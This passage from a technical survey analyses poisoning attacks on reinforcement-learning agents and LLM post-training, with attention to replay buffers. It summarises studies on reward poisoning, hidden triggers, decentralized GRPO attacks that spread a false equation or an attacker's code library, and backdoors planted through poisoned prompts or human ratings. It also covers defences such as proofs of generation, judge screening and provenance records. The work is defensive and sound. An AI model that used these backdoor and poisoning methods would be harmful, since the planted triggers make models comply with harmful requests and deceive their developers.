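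*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when an attack can succeed in a broader class of problems, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. A problem counts as attackable if the attacker can impose a target policy in nearly all episodes while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The test is to search for altered rewards that meet two main requirements. The target action must appear better than every alternative by some margin ε in each state the target policy visits, and the rewards along the target path must stay the same. The attacker then changes rewards only when the agent strays from the path, which happens less and less often. The problem is attackable exactly when the largest achievable ε is above zero.

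Some problems fail this test because actions that share features also share rewards, so the attacker cannot make one look worse without affecting another. The budget needed to attack them grows in proportion to the length of training, even if the agent uses an ordinary algorithm with no defenses. In experiments that approximated standard control tasks with learned linear features, the test distinguished vulnerable cases from robust ones. The theorem does not cover GRPO or language models.

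*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) tested attacks that changed the rewards at a small fraction of training steps, without knowledge of the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics. In most of the control tasks, the agents ended up with much worse policies. The algorithms included DQN and SAC, which normally learn from replay buffers, so the corrupted rewards would have entered the buffer. The paper did not study how the buffer's rules affected the damage.

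*Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (2019) examines when a DQN agent can still learn to cope with an attacker that alters its observations. If the agent samples its memory uniformly and the attacker treats all states alike, attacked experiences must make up less than half of the memory. The underlying condition applies to the experiences drawn for training rather than those stored. If attacked experiences had the inflated priority from the example above, they would make up half of the draws while occupying only 6 percent of the memory.

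An attacker can also use ideas from prioritized replay to choose which data to alter. *CS-GBA* (2026), a study of agents trained on fixed datasets, follows Schaul and colleagues in using the temporal-difference error to find the transitions with the strongest effect on learning.

### Targeted attacks and the value of time

An attacker may want the agent to behave normally except in particular situations. Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, achieved this with Atari agents trained by PPO. They made barely visible changes to the game images the agents saw in training and left the rewards alone. In Breakout, changing 5 percent of the images made agents choose a given action 97 to 99.5 percent of the time whenever a faint watermark appeared. The agents still played capably when the watermark was absent.

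In Seaquest, a harder game, the attacker had to change 25 percent of the images. In one experiment, the agents then chose the intended action in a target situation 66 to 93 percent of the time. For three of the four intended actions, their average score fell from about 1,700 to between 840 and 950, so the developers might have noticed the attack.

This attack required access to the agent's weights, and a version without that access failed in Breakout even when it altered every training image. The attacker also had to keep producing new poison. Foley and colleagues explain that policy-gradient methods normally discard samples from older policies, so poison made for an earlier version of the agent stops having any influence. A replay buffer keeps some of those older samples, so the poison can influence training for longer, although an age limit on stored samples reduces this effect.

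A buffer also gives an attacker time to choose what to change. In most of the reward attacks above, the attacker must decide on each change as the reward arrives. Zhang and colleagues consider attacks on a stored dataset easier, because all the data are available at once. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea developed SleeperNets, a framework for planting hidden triggers in agents. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes the attacker as looking at complete episodes, then selecting which states and rewards to alter before the update. Someone able to edit a replay buffer would have the same opportunity for as long as each episode stayed there. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) lists injecting corrupted transitions into a replay buffer as one way to degrade an agent or cause a targeted failure.

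### Attacks on decentralized GRPO

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) reports the closest language-model experiment to buffer poisoning. Several machines generated answers, shared them and updated their own copies of a model. An attacker controlled one machine in four, whose answers passed the grader but contained something unwanted. The researchers measured how often the other machines' models learned to produce it. The main tests used models with 1.5 billion parameters and five random seeds.

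In one attack, an irrelevant phrase spread to almost all of the honest models' answers within about 40 rounds. In another, the false equation 2 + 2 = 5 appeared in about 90 percent of their answers. In a third, on coding tasks, more than half of the answers included a software library that an attacker might control. In a fourth, the malicious machine submitted needlessly long answers, and the honest models' answers more than doubled in length.

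The attacks worked because GRPO reinforces every token of a rewarded answer, including an unwanted sentence in a correct solution. They did not rely on false rewards, since every machine computed the rewards for itself.

When each machine generated the whole group of answers to its own prompts, the attack lost little strength as the attacker's share fell, because the attacker controlled every answer in the comparison that sets the advantages. The attack failed at very low shares when machines instead contributed a few answers to every group.

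Blagoev and colleagues trained on each answer once, so they did not test replay. Judging by the formulas, a buffer could raise the attacker's effective share of the training data. For example, absolute-advantage replay favors the only correct answer in a group of failures, so it would favor that answer even if it had been tampered with. An age limit would not stop the attacker's machine from submitting more tampered answers.

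*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preference labels, because training with a rule-based grader doesn't use them. This claim does not contradict Blagoev and colleagues, because it assumes centralized training on trusted computers and explicitly leaves out the decentralized case.

### Poisoned prompts, ratings and documents

Even if the computers and the grader can be trusted, the prompts may come from outside. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, or about 2 percent. This planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests. After training on math, a 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 67 percent of test requests containing the trigger, compared with 16 percent for a model trained on clean data.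 The two models had nearly the same math accuracy and were about equally safe when the trigger was absent.

Training went through the prompts five times, but the model generated new answers each time. The attack is therefore most relevant to buffers that store prompts. Such a buffer might sample a poisoned prompt more often than others if its answers earned mixed rewards. Recording only the source of each answer would not reveal the poisoning, because the trainer's own model wrote them all.

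An attacker could also poison the human ratings used to train the reward model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), a malicious annotator adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the ratings reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognizing harmful responses from 75 to 44 percent when the word was present. But the language model trained with the reward model acquired the backdoor only once about 5 percent of the ratings were poisoned.

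In one of Rando and Tramèr's tests, reusing the prompts made an attack succeed. With 3 percent of the ratings poisoned, the attack failed after one pass of PPO over the prompts and succeeded after two. It was still weaker than with 5 percent poisoned and a single pass, even though the model encountered poisoned prompts more often in two passes at 3 percent. Rando and Tramèr infer that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of encounters.

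Souly and colleagues found nearly the opposite for pretraining, where the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three seeds for each configuration, and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Adding 250 such documents worked at every size, but 100 were not enough. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in supervised fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

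Differences in training method may explain the disagreement. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the poisoned text directly. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the model had to produce harmful responses itself before the reward model could reinforce them. Replaying stored answers falls between the two, because the text is fixed, as in imitation, but its weight in the update depends on an advantage and an importance ratio.

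The two findings suggest different weaknesses in the buffer's rules. If the share of poisoned data matters most, the main danger is a false priority, which raises that share in every batch. If the number of uses matters most, the lack of an age or use limit is just as dangerous. In the earlier example, the inflated entry would reach 250 uses after about 316 steps, but these would be repeats of a single text, whereas Souly and colleagues used 250 different documents.

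Souly and colleagues also found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. They suggest that the model has to encounter poison over a certain number of successive updates. If so, replay would help an attacker by reusing a few poisoned entries in many updates. Continued training on clean data weakened the backdoors in their tests, which suggests that a poisoned entry's effect might fade after it leaves the buffer, but nobody has measured how fast this happens with replay.

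Only two of the nine main studies clearly bear on agents that learn from a replay memory, and neither involves a language model.

| Study | What the attacker alters | Replay buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Rewards | None in the main analysis; DQN in an appendix |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Rewards | None in the theory |
| Xu and colleagues | Rewards | Normally part of DQN and SAC, but not studied separately |
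| *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* | Observations | Yes |
| Foley and colleagues | Observations | No |
| Blagoev and colleagues | Answers | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts | No |
| Rando and Tramèr | Human ratings | No |
| Souly and colleagues | Documents and fine-tuning examples | No |

### Recomputing what outsiders report

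A trainer can ignore reported values and compute its own. Advantages and priorities take almost no computation once the trainer has the rewards. Recomputing rewards takes little computation for math answers, but code has to run again in a secure environment, and answers scored by a language-model judge have to be judged again.

INTELLECT-2 recomputes some values and only checks others. Contributors' machines run the generated code and report the rewards, and the trainer verifies that the rewards fall within set bounds. That would catch a reward of 1,000 but not a wrong answer reported as correct. The trusted cluster recomputes the token probabilities. Jaghouar and colleagues did this because the generating software's values were numerically unstable, but it also prevents contributors from falsifying them.

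INTELLECT-2 computes the probabilities with the model from the start of each training step, so every importance ratio starts at 1. If a trainer with a replay buffer did this each time it replayed an answer, the ratio would no longer measure how much the model had changed since generating that answer. The trainer could instead compute the probabilities once, when the answer enters the buffer, using the version of the model that generated it. It would then have to keep recent versions of the model, each of which takes up 62 gigabytes for INTELLECT-2.

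### Proving which model wrote an answer

Contributors might generate answers with a smaller model, an altered one or an old version. INTELLECT-2 guards against this with TOPLOC, a method designed to verify work done on untrusted computers (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, *TOPLOC*, 2025). Every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine records the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden state and compresses them into a 258-byte proof. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and checks that the values match within a tolerance, which is needed because different processors round numbers differently.

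Checking is much faster than generating, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. In INTELLECT-2, creating the proofs slowed generation by about 1 percent, and validators typically checked a sample of the submissions within a minute. In tests by Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, but they expect small changes to a prompt or to the weights to be harder to detect.

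The proof shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A contributor could generate an answer with a cheaper model and use the required one only to compute the hidden states. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checks the probabilities of the chosen tokens, which look different when another model selected them. Blagoev and colleagues tested a similar check that accepted an answer only if each token was among the model's 50 most likely choices. It stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code library, but not the false equation, because "5" was likely enough to pass, or the long answers, which the model itself had written.

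Contributors can also bias training by choosing which honest answers to submit. INTELLECT-2 assigns prompts by a formula that the trainer can reproduce, so machines cannot pick easy ones. Blagoev and colleagues propose, as future work, extending this idea to the random choices made during generation. If all machines used a known random seed and their calculations gave identical results on different hardware, the trainer could reproduce each answer exactly and reject any that differed.

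Such proofs could also protect a buffer's timestamps. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a more recent scheme that rejects rollouts from outdated or modified versions of the model. If a buffer derived an entry's age from the verified model version, nobody could make an old answer look new by changing its date.

None of this detects a malicious web page. Every proof is still valid, because the right model reads the page, generates the answer and receives the correct reward.

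### Screening the content

Blagoev and colleagues also had a second language model judge each answer and set the reward to zero if the answer looked malicious. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge accepted. The honest answers were reference solutions from a math dataset.

| Judge | Irrelevant phrase | False equation | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 3.75 | 1.54 | 74.75 |
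| 14 billion, no written reasoning | 86 | 19.44 | 95 |
| 7 billion | 38 | 7.4 | 83.2 |
| 32 billion | 37 | 1.23 | 96 |

The judge with the best overall detection rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. The largest judge accepted nearly all of them but often missed the irrelevant phrase. In training, the 14-billion-parameter judge completely blocked the phrase and the code library. The false equation spread until about round 50, and then the models unlearned it. The judge did not stop the long answers. For those, the researchers recommend a length limit suited to the task.

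If this judge decided which answers entered a buffer, and a quarter of the incoming answers contained the irrelevant phrase, about 1.6 percent of the admitted answers would still contain it. The judge would also reject a quarter of the honest answers, possibly including unusual solutions worth replaying. The attacks in these tests were not designed to fool the judge, and Blagoev and colleagues expect that some attacks could.

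### Limiting reuse and recording origins

Limits on priority and reuse help even when screening fails. In the insertion example, capping priorities at 5 reduces the draws over 10 steps from 8 to 1.3. The cap also weakens the preference for the answers that prioritized replay is supposed to favor, but this effect would be small for a rule like that of Yoo and colleagues, whose priorities vary little. A limit of three uses per entry needs only a counter, but an attacker could get around it by submitting several versions of the same answer. Limiting how much of each batch can come from one contributor would address that, unless the attacker controls many accounts.

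Age limits reduce the effect of an inserted answer in the same way, but they also discard honest answers from before the attack. INTELLECT-2 typically rejects rollouts from outdated versions of the model, and its servers keep only the last five versions. Keeping only five was partly meant to save disk space, but it also shortens the time in which a submission can affect training.

Provenance is a record of where each entry in the buffer came from. It could include the contributor, the model version, the prompt's source, the grader version and any web pages the agent read. A digital signature over these fields would expose later changes, as long as the people who can edit the buffer do not also hold the signing key. INTELLECT-2 has some of these elements. Contributors upload files through signed links, a ledger records their contributions, and contributors whose files are rejected are penalized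 and removed from the network.

The record takes up little space compared with the answers, but it doesn't prevent poisoning by itself. It is mainly useful after developers discover a poisoned entry, because they can then find every entry from the same contributor or web page and delete them all, as they would delete hacked rollouts. It would also help with accidental contamination, like the few hacks in Countdown-Code's training examples. If the buffer also logs each use of an entry, developers can see when training first used a suspect one and return to a version of the model saved before that step.
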